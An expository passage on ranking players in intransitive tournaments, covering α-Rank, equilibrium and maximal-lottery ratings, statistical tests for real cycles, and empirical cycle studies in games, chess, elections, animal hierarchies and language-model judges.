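*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) treats the players as strategies in a model of evolution and ranks them by the share of time that a population spends on each in the long run. Everyone in the population starts with the same strategy, and occasionally somebody switches to a random alternative. People then tend to copy whoever is doing better, and the number α sets how strongly results affect copying. The new strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next switch.

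If α is very large, a new strategy takes over when it beats the old one and dies out when it loses. Brandt and colleagues describe an equivalent process at a table-tennis table, where the winner stays on to face a random challenger. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the table.

In the long run, the population must leave each player as often as it arrives there. So for each player i, i's share times the number of players who beat i equals the total share of the players i beats. In version 3, E loses to four players and beats only F, so F's share is four times E's. F loses to four players and beats only A, so A's share is four times F's. B, C and D have equal shares, each equal to E's plus F's. The shares are therefore proportional to 16 for A, 5 each for B, C and D, 4 for F and 1 for E.

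In version 1, the population never leaves A once it gets there, so A has a 100% share. More generally, only the top tier keeps any share when α is very large.

α-Rank seems to me closest to what most people would expect of version 3. A comes first, and F ranks above E for having beaten a stronger opponent.

Slutzki and Volij (2002), in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*, derive the same equations from betting. Each player has a price. A bet on player i collects the loser's price whenever i wins and pays out i's price whenever i loses. The prices are fair if every bet breaks even. In version 3, a bet on F collects 16 for beating A and pays out 4 for each of F's four losses, so it breaks even.

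Omidshafiei and colleagues prefer α-Rank to equilibria because equilibria can be hard to compute, a game can have several, and populations that learn or evolve may never settle on one. The first two objections matter little in a round robin, because linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly and maximum entropy picks one if there are several, but the third still applies.

### Copies of a player

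Suppose someone enters extra copies of F in version 3. Each copy beats A, loses to B, C, D and E, and ties with the other copies.

| Number of Fs | Wins: A | Wins: B, C, D (each) | Equilibrium: A | Equilibrium: B, C, D (each) | α-Rank: A | α-Rank: B, C, D (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 44% | 14% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 29% | 18% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 17% | 21% |

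In a ranking by win totals, adding one copy of F brings A level with B, C and D, and adding a second puts A behind them. Under α-Rank, it takes three extra copies to do the same. The equilibrium doesn't change, except that the copies of F split F's one-third weight.

The main argument for the equilibrium is that redundant agents and tasks can't bias the result, so, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, it is safe to include every available one. With win totals, whoever chooses the agents and tasks can influence which agent comes first.

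But copies should count when the list is a fair sample of the opponents a player will meet. If many of those opponents play like F, A will lose more often. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves list the user's loss of control as a drawback, since the user may have good reasons to disagree with the weights the equilibrium assigns.

The protection is also weaker for copies that aren't exact. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) distinguishes cloning-consistency, which requires only that copies not change everyone else's probabilities, from composition-consistency, which also specifies how the copies divide their share. If a second F has the same results against everyone else but beats the first F, it takes the whole third. Two copies of the same program will rarely have identical results over a limited number of matches, so luck can decide which one gets the share.

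Brandt and colleagues compare the methods as ways of choosing a group of winners from a regular game:

| Winners | Monotonic | Stable | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most wins | yes | no | no |
| Top tier | yes | yes | only in a weaker form |
| Positive weight in equilibrium | yes | yes | yes |
| Largest share of time at the table | yes | no | no |

A method is monotonic if a winner who gains a win is still a winner. It is stable if two lists of players have the same winners exactly when the combined list has those winners. Counting wins is not stable. In version 3 with two Fs, A, B, C and D tie for first place, but A would win outright if only those four played.

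The equilibrium does well in this table, but its monotonicity is weaker than Rubinstein's positive responsiveness. An extra win never makes a winner drop out, but it may not add any weight. In version 1, for example, E beats F, yet both have zero weight.

"Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice" uses axioms to characterise maximal lotteries, much as Rubinstein did for win totals. Its axioms are composition-consistency and population-consistency. The second requires that a lottery selected for each of two separate groups of voters also be selected for the two groups combined. Slutzki and Volij give a third set of axioms, for fair bets. Axioms can show what users accept when they choose a method, but users still have to decide whether copies of an alternative should count and whether beating a strong opponent should earn extra credit.

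Even methods with similar aims can select entirely different players. The Banks set contains every player who comes first in some perfectly ranked group that nobody else can join without creating a cycle. In version 3, the Banks set and the bipartisan set both contain everyone except E. But the Technical University of Munich's *tournament solutions* page lists a 2026 paper in which Brandt and Grundbacher show that the two sets can have no player in common.

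### Equilibrium ratings for language models

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that Nash averaging's protection against copies can fail when one side's gain isn't the other's loss. Its example is the game of chicken, in which each of two drivers either swerves or goes straight. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 11/12 of the time. In each of the other two, one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

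The first equilibrium has the highest entropy, so the method picks it. But if "straight" appears twice as an option, the driver who goes straight can choose evenly between the copies. That raises the entropy of the other two equilibria to 0.693, just above the first's 0.689, so the method no longer picks the first. The paper proposes a different selection method that still picks the first equilibrium in this example.

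The other limit is that the result depends on whose votes go into the table. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. Each preference is held by 80% of the group. If 51% of users speak English, the maximal lottery gives model 1 all the probability. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each.

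Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst-case win rate over a range of possible user mixes. If any mix is possible, the robust lottery in this example picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. It wins at least 40% of the time against any model in either group. Always picking model 1 guarantees only 20%, because Spanish speakers so often prefer model 3.

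They also tried both lotteries on votes from Arena, grouped by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, the robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones.

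Robust lotteries still protect against copies, including inferior ones such as older versions of a model. But they violate population-consistency, one of the two axioms that single out maximal lotteries. A lottery can be the robust choice for each of two sets of possible user mixes but not for their combination.

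## How can a real cycle be told from chance or missing results?

Every method so far starts from a table of results. If the table comes from a limited number of matches, luck can create a cycle that the underlying game doesn't have, or hide one that it does have.

If three equal players each play one another once, all eight patterns of results are equally likely and two of them are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 1/4. Cycles can also arise by chance among unequal players. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.098, and the probability of the opposite cycle is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072. The total chance of a cycle is 0.17, although the underlying game is transitive.

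One match per pair is weak evidence for telling a real cycle from chance. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, their results form a circular triad with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. If the three instead have a true order, and the better player wins 70% of the time, the probability is 0.21. Seeing one circular triad therefore multiplies the odds of a real cycle by less than two. In a larger group, chance cycles are almost certain. Twenty players in a true order, with the same win rate, form an average of 239 circular triads in a single round robin.

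### More games per pair

Playing each pair several times and counting the majority as the result separates the cases. These are the probabilities that the results form a cycle:

| Games per pair | True order (70%, 70%, 80%) | Real cycle (70% each) | Three equal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 37% | 25% |
| 3 | 11% | 49% | 25% |
| 11 | 1.6% | 78% | 25% |
| 51 | under 0.01% | 99.6% | 25% |

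Extra games don't change the last column because there is no favourite to identify. Near-ties are almost as hard to resolve. If the favourite's win rate is δ above one half, the majority result is right 98% of the time after roughly 1/δ² games. That is 25 games for a 70% win rate, 100 for 60% and 10,000 for 51%.

If A and B are nearly equal and both clearly beat C, the three can't form a cycle, and only the order of A and B is in doubt. A near-tie leaves a cycle possible when A clearly beats B, B clearly beats C, and A and C are nearly equal, or when all three are close.

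### Fewer triads than coin tosses?

Kendall and Babington Smith's test checks whether there are fewer circular triads than coin tosses would produce. It uses the same triad count as their coefficient of consistence. With six players, coin tosses produce five triads on average, none 2.2% of the time and at most one 5.1% of the time. If the six-player example consisted of single matches, version 2, which has no triads, would therefore pass at the usual 5% level. Version 1, which has one triad, would just miss, despite being one result away from a perfect order. Version 3 has five triads, the average for coin tosses.

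Passing this test shows only that the players aren't all equal, not that the game is transitive. The earlier 20-player game where the last player beats the first is cyclic, but it passes easily because it has far fewer triads than coin tosses would give. Conversely, a transitive game in which every favourite wins 51% of the time looks just like coin tosses. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya call the assumption of equal players often unrealistic, so we may learn little by rejecting it.

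Biologists use a similar baseline. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, researchers gave female fish a choice between two males at a time, from a set of three, and assumed that each female preferred the male she spent more time near. They then tested whether more than 75% of females chose transitively, since 75% would do so if they chose at random. Ten females would be too few to show a significant result at the 5% level, because the probability that all ten would choose transitively by chance is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056.

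Counting triads is also a weak way to detect departures from a rating model. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 players with ten comparisons per pair, in a game that was additive apart from two overlapping triads. The triad count detected the departure in 7.8% of simulations, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms. Their own test, which adds up the squared differences between the average results and the fitted rating differences, detected it in 81.8%. But their test checks for additivity, and many transitive games aren't additive, so a rejection doesn't establish a cycle.

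### Testing transitivity itself

A more direct test assumes that the game is transitive and looks for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, traces one such test to Iverson and Falmagne in 1985. The test measures how much better win rates can fit the results when they are unrestricted than when they must be transitive.

When three players' results form a cycle, the smallest change that would make them transitive is to move the closest of the three results just past 50%. The evidence for a cycle is therefore no stronger than the evidence for its closest result. If A beats B in 90 games out of 100, B beats C in 90, and C beats A in 55, the evidence for a cycle is weak because 55 wins out of 100 is weak evidence that C really is the better player against A.

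A simpler version tests each pair separately. All three wins must be significant to confirm a cycle chosen in advance. At the 5% level, each winner needs at least 59 wins in 100 games. Four games per pair are too few, since even a 4–0 result has a 1 in 16 chance between equal players. Anyone who searches hundreds of triads for a cycle needs a stricter threshold, because some triads will pass by luck.

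If such a test finds no significant cycle, there may simply be too few games. Toyoda therefore reverses the hypotheses, assuming that the game is not transitive and looking for enough evidence to reject that. For each triad and each of the two directions in which it could form a cycle, the test adds up the evidence from results that contradict the cycle. If a player wins a share x of n games, the contribution is

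2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))].

This is roughly the square of the result's distance from 50%, measured in standard errors. The test statistic is the smallest total over all triads and both directions. If it exceeds 4.23, the test confirms transitivity at the 5% level. The thresholds for the 10% and 1% levels are 2.95 and 7.29.

Suppose A wins 70 of 100 games against B and 80 of 100 against C, while B wins 70 of 100 against C. Only A's wins over C contradict the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and they contribute 38.5. The other two results contradict the opposite cycle and contribute 16.5 each, for a total of 32.9. The test statistic is the smaller total, 32.9, which easily confirms transitivity. With the same percentages from ten games per pair, the statistic is only 3.3, so the test can't confirm transitivity at the 5% level. A test for cycles wouldn't reject transitivity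 either, so both possibilities remain open.

Adding players doesn't increase the risk of wrongly confirming transitivity. If the game isn't transitive, at least one triad violates it, and the test can go wrong only if that triad passes. But a game that really is transitive becomes harder to confirm, because every triad has to pass and there are more of them.

Toyoda uses the stricter definition of transitivity, in which ties count as well as wins. An earlier test by Haddenhorst and colleagues assumes that no pair's win probability is within a chosen distance of 50%. In simulations with two exact ties, the earlier test wrongly confirmed transitivity far more than 5% of the time, and its error rate rose with more games. The error rate of Toyoda's test stayed close to 5%. When every favourite won 55% of the time, the earlier test was generally better at confirming a true order. Toyoda's test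 also requires the same number of games for every pair.

### Cycles from changing preferences

Even a statistically certain cycle in a person's choices can have more than one explanation. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the study had classified people using an index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using two models of transitive preference. One requires win rates to be transitive. In the other, a person always has an order in mind, but the order varies from one choice to the next.

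Someone who picks at random among the three orders in the modern version of Condorcet's example before each choice will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X two-thirds of the time each. The win rates form a cycle, although every choice follows an order. Any single order agrees with at most two of the three wins in a cycle, so choices made this way can't produce win rates that add up to more than 2. A cycle with win rates of 70% each adds up to 2.1 and needs another explanation.

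### Resampling the games

The bootstrap estimates how much results would vary if someone repeated the competition. It draws games at random from the original data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Repeating this many times shows how often a cycle appears or disappears.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight language models playing Werewolf, a game in which two players secretly work against the other six. One model scored a win over another whenever its team won and the other's lost. Over all 31,472 games, the results were transitive, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first and GPT-5 mini last.

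The researchers then drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of the same size. These contained an average of 0.047 cycles, so at least 95% of them had none. In samples of only 1,000 games each, the average rose to 2.048. The full data contain no cycle, so all of these cycles arose by chance. A study with only 1,000 games could easily have reported cycles among the models.

The order is less certain than the absence of cycles. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second and GPT-5.2 third, but the 95% intervals for their ranks were 2–3 and 2–4. The two can swap places without creating a cycle, because they are neighbours in the order. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that similar models need substantially more games than mismatched ones, and suggest scheduling games where the result is most uncertain.

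The bootstrap can't correct an unlucky original sample. Suppose three equal players happen to form a cycle in which each beats the next in 55 of 100 games. About 55% of bootstrap samples will contain the same cycle because they are drawn from these chance results, so that percentage is not the probability that the cycle is real.

New data are a better check, because a real cycle should appear again. Singh and Davidov rejected additivity in each of nine seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), then listed the teams involved in observed cycles, such as 12 of the 30 teams in 2023–24. They call the pattern pervasive, but under their rule evenly split results can count as part of a cycle. The lists also change a lot between seasons. When the lists for two seasons are compared, on average about 30% of the teams on at least one list are on both, and two random lists of 12 teams would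 average about 26%. The lists are therefore weak evidence of real cycles, though they don't rule out cycles within a season, because teams change between seasons.

### Missing results

Sometimes a missing result doesn't matter. In version 1, for example, we could lose any one of 11 results and still know that the game is hybrid. But if the observed wins contain no cycle, a perfect ranking is still possible.

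This makes it easy to mistake missing results for evidence of a ranking. In a knockout competition, every player except the champion loses once, so the results contain no cycles and always fit a ranking, even if the same players would form a cycle in a round robin. Singh and Davidov prove that their test can't detect a cycle from such data.

Filling the gaps with coin tosses creates the opposite error. Suppose we know only that A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to F. There are 1,024 ways to fill in the other ten results, and only one makes the tournament transitive. The filled tables have six circular triads on average, compared with five when all 15 results are coin tosses.

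Shizuka and McDonald found in simulations that filling in missing results at random overstates intransitivity, and Strang and colleagues explain why. With n players, ratings can vary in n − 1 independent ways, and each pair beyond n − 1 adds another way for results to depart from the ratings. Independent random results spread their variation evenly over all these ways, so the ranked part's average share is only 2/n in a full round robin of coin tosses. With more than four players, most of the variation is cyclic on average. The same calculation applies to uncertainty in observed results, so noisy data from a full round robin also tend to look too cyclic.

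Studies of animal dominance often lack results for some pairs. *Dominance relationships in a family pack of captive arctic wolves* warns that the usual index of linearity is too low when some pairs never interact, so a low value may not mean that cycles exist. An alternative, triangle transitivity, uses only triads in which all three pairs have interacted. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* uses both measures and compares them with 5,000 data sets in which the winner of each encounter was randomised. Pairs that never interacted still have no result in the randomised data.

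The reason a result is missing also matters. *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* covers 1969 to 2013, so some females were never adults in the group at the same time. The researchers used a randomisation test that distinguishes pairs who could not meet from pairs whom nobody saw interact. The p-value for a linear hierarchy was 0.079, which they describe as consistent with linearity, but this is fairly weak evidence. They also report a p-value of 0.921 for non-linearity, which adds no information because the two values sum to 1.

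The Werewolf study has a similar issue. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also compared the 28 possible pairs of models as teams, and 368 of the 756 entries in the resulting table were zero. They suggest that these missing comparisons may explain why the ranking of pairs was inconclusive. But 336 of the zeros are there because the method never compares two pairs that share a model, so only 32 are comparisons that could have happened and didn't.

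### Unobserved players

Even a complete, error-free table covers only the players listed. Balduzzi and colleagues' warning about partly observed cycles applies even to a player who loses to everyone, such as F in version 2. Suppose a new player, G, beats A, B, C, D and E but loses to F. Now F beats G, G beats A, and A beats F. F's weight in the equilibrium mixture rises from zero to 1/3, although none of its earlier results has changed.

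One newcomer can make a transitive game cyclic or hybrid. The game becomes cyclic if the newcomer beats the top player and loses to the bottom one, whatever happens in the other matches. It stays transitive only if the newcomer loses to everyone above some point in the existing order and beats everyone below it. A newcomer to version 2 has 64 possible sets of results, of which 7 keep the game transitive, 16 make it cyclic and 41 make it hybrid.

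A cyclic game is much harder to change by adding a player. It becomes hybrid only if the newcomer beats everyone or loses to everyone, which accounts for 2 of the newcomer's 64 possible sets of results in version 3. No newcomer can make a hybrid or cyclic game transitive, because the existing cycles remain.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that a finite group of players supports no strong claims about the whole game without further assumptions. If, for example, the observed players are assumed to be a random sample from a larger population, the share of their triads that are circular is an unbiased estimate of the share in that population. A small sample can still easily miss a cycle that depends on a rare kind of player.

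## Which kinds occur in practice?

If coin tosses decided every result, most games with five or more players would be cyclic. This baseline is useful for real data and easy to calculate from tier sizes. Of the 64 patterns for four players, 24 are transitive, 24 are cyclic and 16 are hybrid. Each hybrid pattern has one player above or below a circular triad, with four choices for that player and two directions for the triad.

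For larger games, we can count the cyclic patterns by taking the total and subtracting the patterns whose top tier leaves somebody out. Seven players have 2,097,152 patterns. If the top tier has one player, it can be any of the seven, and the other six can have any of 32,768 patterns among themselves, which makes 229,376. Top tiers of three, four, five and six players add 4,480, 6,720, 22,848 and 156,240. The remaining 1,677,488 patterns are cyclic.

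| Players | Transitive | Cyclic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 53.1% | 35.2% |
| 6 | 2.2% | 68.1% | 29.7% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 80.0% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 96.2% | 3.8% |

A regular game avoids being cyclic only if some group of players beats everyone outside it. A group of k players out of n must win all k(n−k) of its matches against outsiders. The easiest case is a single player who beats everyone or loses to everyone, which takes only n − 1 results. This happens about once in 13,000 games with 20 players and about once in 5.6 trillion with 50.

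Large games are usually cyclic even when the players differ in strength. Suppose 50 players have a true order of strength, but each pair has a 10% chance that the weaker player beats the stronger. The game is then cyclic about 98.7% of the time, although the order agrees with about 90% of the results. With 100 players, it is cyclic more than 99.99% of the time.

### Samples from nine games

Vadori and Savani drew nine samples from each of the nine games on which they tested their decomposition. They drew three at random for each target size of 50, 75 and 100 players. Of the 81 samples, 67 were cyclic and 14 were hybrid. None was transitive, and even the hybrid ones contained a very large cycle. Seven of the hybrid samples came from AlphaStar, five from Connect Four and two from Go on a small board.

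Some of the 81 samples are identical, so they are not independent evidence. In 5,3-Blotto, each side divides five units among three fields. This gives only 21 strategies, so all nine samples are the same complete game. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck, has 64 strategies in the data, so six of its samples are also identical. Counting each repeated game once leaves 68 samples, of which 54 are cyclic.

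At this size, knowing that a tournament is cyclic tells you little about how well a ranking fits it. Every sample of tic-tac-toe and of 5,3-Blotto was cyclic, but Elo ratings predicted winners far better in tic-tac-toe than in 5,3-Blotto. Knowing that a tournament is hybrid is more informative because, if there are no ties, it must contain a group of players who each beat everyone outside the group.

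AlphaStar's training may explain why it produced half of the hybrid samples. Its developers trained new agents to beat the earlier ones, but didn't train the earlier ones to defend against the new ones. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that the earliest agents therefore behave as if they were designed to lose. One agent that loses to all the others is enough to make a sample hybrid, as in the 20-player AlphaStar example.

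### A cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ Go strategies

Samples contain only a tiny fraction of a game's possible strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues put the number of behaviourally different strategies for tic-tac-toe above 10⁵⁶⁷. For some games, however, it is possible to prove that long cycles exist without listing the strategies.

The proof gives each strategy a number and has it play as follows:

1. Open with moves that spell out its own number in code.
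2. Read the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
3. Look up the two numbers in a table that specifies who should win.
4. Play to produce that result, losing on purpose if necessary.

This works as long as both players can finish exchanging numbers while either of them can still win. In Go, each player can use half of the board, which has 180 points if the centre stays empty, and encode a number in the order they fill those points. There are 180! possible orders, which is more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Both results remain possible because either player can resign.

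The table can contain any pattern of results. If it puts 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in order, except that the last beats the first, they form a single cycle. The same proof shows that Go has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in perfect order. The proof therefore shows which patterns exist in the game, but not how common they are.

These strategies also don't much resemble ordinary play, since a player using one might resign a winning position because of the opponent's number. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to use them.

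The method gives only a lower bound on cycle length, and the bound is much lower for smaller games. In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits, enough to produce any pattern among 47 strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, neither player can send anything before choosing, so the method finds no cycle, although the game has one.

The complete game of Go is hybrid. Suppose two strategies play a pair of games, swapping colours after the first. A strategy that plays perfectly with both colours can tie this match but never lose it, so it belongs to no cycle. Since the game has cycles but none includes every strategy, it is neither transitive nor cyclic. The same reasoning applies to chess and tic-tac-toe, but not to poker or StarCraft, where some information is hidden from players and every deterministic strategy may be beatable. A sample without a perfect strategy can still be cyclic, as most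 of the Go samples were.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how much cycling there is among strategies of similar strength. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, where many strategies beat one another in cycles.

To test this, they generated about 1,000 programs for each of several board games. Some programs searched up to nine moves ahead and then played at random. Others did the same but tried to lose. A third group chose moves by simulating 10, 100 or 1,000 continuations. Different random seeds produced up to 50 versions of each program. For StarCraft II, they used 900 existing AlphaStar agents instead.

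Width was measured by the number of strategies in each Nash cluster. All nine of the tested games that people play for fun had the predicted shape, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. In Blotto, which people mainly use to study game theory, the clusters instead kept growing towards the top, because a strong player has to mix over more and more ways of arranging the same units.

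The shape also affected training. In the real games, a training method cycled when it kept only a few strategies at a time, but above a certain number it nearly always reached the strongest strategy. In a purely cyclic disc game, it cycled no matter how many strategies it kept.

The shape depends partly on how the researchers chose the programs. In the board games, the bottom half of the spinning top contains programs that they built to lose. A sample with many programs of middling strength can also have large clusters in the middle simply because it has more programs that could form them. In AlphaStar, the bottom consists of early agents that later ones learned to beat. Czarnecki and colleagues expect that a more even sample of StarCraft strategies would have only the upper half of the shape.

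They also examined an invented game with only 161 strategies, so they didn't need a sample. It too was widest in the middle, with clusters of up to 40 strategies. This shows that the shape can occur without selective sampling, at least in a game designed for the purpose.

When the number-coding proof is applied to tic-tac-toe players who search to a fixed depth, the guaranteed cycle length falls as the depth increases. This is weaker evidence that stronger play has fewer cycles, because the guaranteed length can fall even if the true length doesn't.

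### Human chess and StarCraft

Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human chess. They had more than a billion recorded games from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sampled 120,000 Lichess games a month, or 1.44 million a year.

Each "player" in their table is a band of ratings. Each entry is one band's average score against another, with both colours counted equally. If two bands had no games for one colour assignment, the researchers filled in the score that Elo ratings predict. They then counted circular triads and measured Nash clusters. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year studied, from 2013 to 2020.

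This range also contains most of the players. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck there because they face so many different counter-strategies. But the same pattern could appear even if human chess had no cycles. Two neighbouring bands have almost equal strength, so luck can decide which beats the other in the data. If the bands are 10 points apart, the stronger should win about 51.4% of games. Leaving draws aside, it takes roughly 4,800 games to identify the favourite with 98% confidence. Chance cycles are therefore likely wherever the table uses real games between close bands. They are less likely at the extremes, where there are fewer games and more of the table comes from Elo predictions, which never contain cycles.

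Averaging over bands can also hide real cycles. Three players with incompatible styles may beat one another in a cycle, but if all three are rated around 1500, they belong to the same band and their results against one another never appear in the table. The study therefore can't show how often individual players form cycles.

Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players of chess and StarCraft II. Their chess data came from Lichess and included more than 4.7 million games played by over 40,000 players between August 2019 and May 2020. Every game was between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200. Their StarCraft II data included more than 1.7 million tournament games between about 20,000 players. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs who had met many times and fitted a single disc to those results.

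For pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, the chess disc was transitive. The StarCraft disc was less clearly transitive, even for pairs who had met more than 200 times. The researchers conclude that both games are transitive among these players and that chess appears more so.

The conclusion is about the disc, not every result, so a game could still count as transitive even if it is hybrid or has many circular triads. Requiring more meetings per pair makes each win rate more accurate but leaves fewer pairs, and so fewer loops in which a contradiction could appear. This makes a ranking easier to fit.

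The two chess studies are compatible. One found most cycling in the middle of the rating scale, and the other found a good fit to a ranking near the top, as the spinning-top hypothesis predicts. But they used different units and measures, so they support the hypothesis only weakly.

### Elections and animal groups

Elections should produce fewer cycles than deciding each pair of candidates by coin toss, because each voter's own order is consistent. If each voter in a large electorate picks one of the six orders of three candidates at random, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8%, compared with 25% for coin tosses. Real voters have more in common than voters who pick orders at random. If voters and candidates are all on one line from left to right, and every voter prefers closer candidates, the candidate closest to the median voter beats all the others.

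Adrian van Deemen (2014) collected 37 studies covering 265 elections in *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*. The studies reported the paradox in 25 of the elections, or 9.4%. This is close to 8.8%, but probably by coincidence, because the elections varied widely in size and researchers may be more likely to study an election if they suspect a cycle. A study that checks only whether one candidate beats all the others will miss cycles lower down, such as the loop of B, C and D in version 1, so it may understate how many elections are hybrid.

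Animal dominance seems to be much closer to a perfect order. *The Network Motif Architecture of Dominance Hierarchies* (Shizuka and McDonald, 2015) compared records published over 80 years. In nearly all groups, transitive triads were common and cyclic ones very rare. The pattern didn't vary systematically with the type of animal, group size, or whether the group was wild or captive.

Even when circular triads are rare, they can prevent a perfect ranking. Ten animals form 120 triads, so if 1% of them are circular, the group has about one. A group of ten with exactly one circular triad is hybrid, because a tier of more than three animals would contain at least two such triads. Small animal groups are therefore likely to be transitive or hybrid, while a large sample of game strategies is usually cyclic. Much of this contrast may come from the number of players rather than from any difference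 between animals and games.

### Language models as judges

People increasingly ask language models to compare things in pairs, and these comparisons can also form cycles. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, tested three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models decided which of two people in need of housing or emergency care should have priority.

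The housing cases came from St. Louis and included 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The fourth group was 500 emergency patients. For each group, every model judged all 435 pairs among 30 representative cases, then a random 40% of the pairs in the full group. For the families, 40% is about 97,000 comparisons.

The researchers measured two kinds of consistency. They calculated Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence, and they ran the whole procedure twice to see how closely the two rankings agreed.

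Llama had the highest coefficient in all four groups, while Qwen had the lowest in three and DeepSeek in the fourth. But Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs in every group. This is possible because a judge who repeats the same cyclic answers in every run will produce the same ranking each time, despite a low coefficient. The coefficient can also be perfect when the rankings are unrelated, if the judge makes up a new random order for each run.

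Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added cases. They contrast this with an Elo model with evenly spaced cases, where each added case extends the range, most pairs become easier to judge, and the share shrinks roughly as 1/n². They conclude that the language models' errors don't follow this pattern.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers drew the cases in the smaller groups at random from the full ones, and a random subset has, on average, the same share of circular triads as the group it came from. The share would therefore have stayed constant even if the judgments had followed the Elo model perfectly. The result does support the paper's practical advice to estimate the share from a small sample before producing a full ranking.

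In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used cycles to decide which comparisons to trust. Two judges, GPT-5 and the open model M-Prometheus-14B, compared answers by 20 language models to 80 questions. Each question had five wordings, so the judges produced 400 tables of 190 comparisons each, or 76,000 comparisons per judge.

For each table, the researchers counted inconsistent loops of three or four models. They included some loops with ties, so if A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, the three count as inconsistent even though they don't form a cycle of wins. Tables with more of these loops tended to produce rankings further from the public Arena leaderboard.

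They then kept the 25 most consistent of the 50 tables in each subject and built rankings from random selections of 20. This raised the average rank correlation with Arena from about 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from about 0.83 to 0.86 with M-Prometheus-14B. For GPT-5, nearly all of the net gain came from two of the eight subjects, information extraction and writing, and the humanities ranking got worse.

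### The judge's cycles and the players' cycles

The rules of Go determine who wins a game between two programs, but when a language model judges two answers, the result also depends on the judge. A cycle in these comparisons may therefore come from the judge and not from the models that wrote the answers.

Cycles on individual questions and cycles in the combined results can occur separately. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge ranks three models' answers to three questions, and the three rankings match those of the voters in the modern version of Condorcet's example. The combined results then have a cycle, although no single question does. The cycle comes from the models' different strengths, and removing the tables with the most loops wouldn't get rid of it. Conversely, a judge may contradict itself on many individual questions while its errors cancel out, leaving a perfect order overall.

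Some of a judge's cycles come from how people pose the question. A judge that always prefers the first option would give random results if the options were in random order. To reduce this problem, Huang and colleagues had M-Prometheus-14B judge each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, they compared the scores the judge gave each answer on its own.

Changing the order, the wording or the judge is a better check on a comparison than repeating it exactly, because a model with little randomness in its output will usually repeat its mistakes. In the Werewolf study, the game determined which team won, not a judge, so the main alternative explanation for a cycle was chance.

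In the housing and emergency cases, the comparisons are judgments about who needs help more, rather than matches. If the judge's answers form a cycle, any ranking must contradict at least one of them. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, a person's priority can then depend on an arbitrary feature of the ranking method.
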